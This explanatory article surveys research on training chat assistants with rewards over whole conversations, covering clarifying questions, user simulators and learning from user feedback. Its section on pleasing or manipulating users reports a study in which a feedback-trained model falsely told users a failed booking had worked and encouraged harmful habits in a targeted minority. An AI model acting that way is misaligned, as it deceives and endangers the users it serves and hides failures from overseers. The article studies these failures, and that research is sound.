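Here h is the conversation so far, y is the reply, f is the turns that follow, g is the user's goal and R is the score for the whole conversation. The ordinary reward r(x, y) does not count anything after y. Because f is not known in advance, a user simulator and the model generate some possible continuations, and their average score is an estimate of V.

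Suppose a user asks for "the northern total". There is a 60% chance that she means March and a 40% chance that she means the year so far. If the assistant guesses March, it is right at once 60% of the time. In the other cases she objects, and the assistant recovers half the time:

V(guess) = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80

If it asks which period she means, it ends with the right total 95% of the time, but the question costs her some time, which the score counts as 0.10:

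V(ask) = 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85

Asking is better than guessing. But a rater who sees only the first reply compares a total that has a 60% chance of being right with a question that gives no total, and most raters would choose the total.

The objective favours answering without a clarifying question when one reading is likely enough. If the likelier reading has probability p, a guess is worth p + 0.5(1 − p), which exceeds the 0.85 for asking once p is above 70%.

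### Learning what to ask

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that models rarely ask questions because raters prefer a complete but presumptuous answer. They took factual questions that annotators had answered differently and, for each answer, simulated a user who wanted it. The model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied, and the model gave each one a final answer. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

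If three of five users mean American football and two mean soccer, a direct answer can score at most 0.6, while a clarifying question that leads four of them to the right answer scores 0.8. If the scores are equal, the direct answer ranks higher, which discourages pointless questions. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-ranked replies.

The table shows how well the final answers matched what the users wanted, as F1 scores out of 100:

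| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on simulated later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Rating questions by looking ahead in the conversation produced better questions than rating them on the spot, by 4 to 6 points. Deciding when to ask was much harder. The Llama 2 version that could choose when to ask scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the choice was random, and its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous only 54% of the time.

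Asking clarifying questions also raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9, even though these needed no clarification. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated users knew the answers, so the gain could instead come from hints in their replies. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but this would not catch subtler hints.

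M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to ask many questions in a row. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model questioned a simulated user, who knew every detail but revealed only what the model asked about, and then wrote a full description. The reward was the fraction of hidden details that the description recovered, so recovering six of eight earned 0.75.

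For each request, the model played out 32 conversations. Training then increased the likelihood of the choices the model made in conversations whose reward was above the group's average. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and most recent work on conversations uses something similar.

When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could ask nothing, the trained model did no better than the original (13.6% compared with 14.8%), so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. When it could decide when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Like Zhang's models, it learned what to ask more easily than when to ask.

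### Rewarding the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* uses a score R that adds up success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

One of its examples is a request for a program that splits a text file into words. The first candidate reply was a program that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not asked for. The second began with questions about the splitting method, error handling and installation of the necessary software package. A judge of helpfulness preferred the first reply. A check of the result gave both replies zero, because the program was wrong and the second reply contained no program. When the reward included simulated later turns, the second reply scored much higher.

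The researchers tried looking one, two and three turns ahead and judged two the best compromise between benefit and cost. They report an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best comparison, but this is a relative gain for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. On 200 hard maths problems, the trained model solved 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the same model prompted to ask questions, a difference of eight problems.

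The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a reading test it had not trained on. It did so for 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also for 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Such unnecessary questions would annoy a user who has already explained everything.

Many newer methods play out a complete conversation and give it one score, which makes it hard to tell which replies helped. For example, a good early question gets a low score if a bad formula follows it. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) spreads the score over the turns. In its maths tutoring example, the assistant's first reply soon received the largest share, which the paper links to the value of resolving ambiguity early.

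### Tests with people

Liu and colleagues, who proposed rewriting the conversation as one request, doubt that training models to ask questions is the right approach, because users expect an immediate provisional answer and dislike being asked repeatedly. Only tests with people can show whether this doubt is justified.

Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document, such as a blog post, with either the original model, the original model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model. Compared with the original model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than the prompted model, which some users found repetitive. One user complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

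In the image study, 76 people each saw six photographs and tried to describe them well enough for an assistant to recreate them. They could stop answering the assistant's questions at any time. With the trained model, the recreated images matched the photographs better, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time. Counting questions understates the effort, though, because in simulations training made each question 22 to 37 words longer.

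People accept helpful questions, at least in tasks where they can't easily say everything at the start. Someone who has already explained the problem may be less patient.

A third study, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), found that the result depends on how the user is simulated in training. The researchers trained copies of one small model in the same way, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was the usual kind, a language model instructed to act like a user. Another was a model fine-tuned on real people's messages to ChatGPT from a public collection of conversations.

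In the study, 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The table also gives results on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users with a checklist for each:

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.1% | |
| Role-playing model | 53.6% | 50.6% |
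| Role-playing model with varied personas | 57.7% | not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 58.1% |

The training scores of the assistant that practised with the role-playing model rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people could not tell this assistant from the original.

This seems to conflict with *CollabLLM*, which also used a role-playing simulator and produced an assistant that users liked. *CollabLLM* started from a larger model, and its reward included a check of the result. Its participants also rated one assistant each instead of comparing two, so the two studies may disagree less than it appears from their headline figures.

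### Simulated users who are too easy

In the worked example, asking scores higher than guessing only because half of the wrong guesses stay wrong. If the simulated user kept explaining until the assistant recovered from 80% of its wrong guesses, guessing would be worth 0.92 and training would favour it. An overly patient simulator can therefore teach the assistant to guess, the habit the method is meant to remove.

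Simulated users tend to be more cooperative and less varied than real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start, cooperated when the agent made mistakes and never showed real frustration. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites other research in which simulated people answered questions more accurately than real ones and differed less from one another.

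Suh and colleagues found that using a bigger role-playing model brought no significant gain, probably because a model that writes better doesn't necessarily write more like a user. A bigger simulator did help when they had fine-tuned it on real messages.

Letting the simulated user quit early didn't help much either. M R and colleagues also trained a model with users who could stop answering at any point. When tested with such users, it recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with patient users. The impatient users differed only in when they stopped, and never became curt or complained. *MIMESIS* (2026) goes further by using a trained simulator's thoughts and reactions to write coaching notes on the assistant's replies.

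Simulators that learn from real messages have limits too. Suh's team used conversations from 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and people may behave differently with a better assistant. The gains were largest in creative writing, and the team found no significant difference between the two simulators in maths and coding. The bookkeeper might therefore get a more attentive assistant that still can't explain why SUMIFS returns 0.

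### Learning from real users' reactions

Companies can train on the complaints they already have instead of using simulators. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o search about 149,000 ChatGPT conversations for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. Each reply that a user complained about became the worse example in a pair. GPT-4o then summarised what the user wanted and wrote a better reply, which produced 20,281 training pairs.

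Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, improved from 24.3% to 34.9% on one benchmark and from 15.4% to 32.4% on another. Most of this gain came from learning to write like GPT-4o. The model reached 32.5% and 30.5% when trained on a similar number of reply pairs written and judged entirely by GPT-4o, with no user complaints. The complaints may have added about two points on each benchmark.

The data are also skewed toward dissatisfied users, who give more feedback than satisfied ones, and some of what they want is harmful. The researchers told the model that wrote the better replies to keep them safe, but accept that this is not foolproof.

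Liu, Zhang and Choi studied the same kind of data in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and were less optimistic. Fewer than 3% of the replies they sampled were refusals, so complaints mostly concerned bad answers. Praise was a less reliable guide to answer quality. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised the model for answers it should have refused to give.

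The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies in several ways and trained an older model, Vicuna-7B, on the results:

| Training data | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Long, complex requests (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Random replies, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Replies that drew complaints, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Replies that drew complaints, rewritten to address the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

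Using the complaint helped on short questions but hurt on long ones. Another model, Mistral-7B, fell from 56.2 to 31.8 on the long requests. The researchers suggest this may be because these requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to look for unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is useful but the way it is scored is flawed. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them, with and without a user's complaint. A strong model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. Yet in the cases where the strong model succeeded only with the complaint, a language-model judge preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time.

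That is a fair criticism of Liu's experiment, which also used language models as judges. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps to repair one answer, and did not train a model on the repairs. They also found that only about half of real complaints contained a lesson that applied to other users. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a fault in the recipe. In the bookkeeper's case, learning to check whether dates are stored as text would help the assistant with other users, but her column layout matters only to her.

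### Learning to please or manipulate the user

A model trained on users' reactions can raise its score by influencing those reactions instead of improving its answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, to produce more of the replies that earned a thumbs-up.

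In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had worked. In another, users talked about harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those habits when this earned approval.

The model did this even when only 2% of users rewarded the behaviour. It identified those users from the description of each user and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, because they measure average behaviour.

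Safeguards worked only partly. Including safety examples in the training data had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of it. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of booking at all.

The study used only simulated users, designed to have these weaknesses. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of real users to have them. The result is also consistent with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which included a reward based on thumbs-up data.

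Looking further ahead in the conversation doesn't remove the danger that the assistant learns to convince users it has helped when it hasn't. A simulated chat of a few turns ends before the traveller gets to the airport and finds out there is no ticket. It is safer to score results that the assistant can't change by persuading the user, such as whether the booking exists or the formula returns 14,000. The image study does this by counting recovered details. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tests rewards based on the simulated user's ratings, which are more exposed to the problem.

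### The cost of long conversations

In the worked example, asking beats guessing by 0.05, which is small next to the luck in any one conversation. If the trainer plays out n conversations after each reply, the typical error in the estimated gap is:

√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.05) / n) = √(0.2075 / n)

The gap reaches twice this error only when n is about 330. Training can use far fewer conversations per request because errors average out over many requests, but it still needs many conversations overall. The image study simulated 256 conversations at each step for up to 300 steps, or up to 76,800 in total, and each one needed an assistant, a simulated user and a judge.

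Most teams therefore keep conversations short. *CollabLLM* looked two turns ahead, and Suh's team stopped after five exchanges, which covers 91% of the real conversations in its data. Williams's team tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable. Suh's team also suggests starting short simulations from the middle of real conversations, so the simulator has less time to drift from how people behave. These methods don't capture how a user's trust changes over a month.

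### Deployed assistants

The models in these experiments were small and open, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. There is little public evidence that companies have trained major assistants on the outcomes of whole conversations with simulated users, though labs publish few details of their training. There is better evidence that companies learn from users' reactions, as with GPT-4o and other cases that Williams and colleagues cite.

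A 2023 paper by Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research describes a companion chatbot that real customers used. The company trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether the conversation continued, and used it to choose among several candidate replies. It did not retrain the chatbot itself. In tests on new users, conversations became up to 70% longer. The company treated this as a success, but conversations can also grow longer because the chatbot is failing, as when a bookkeeper keeps writing back because each formula it suggests doesn't work.
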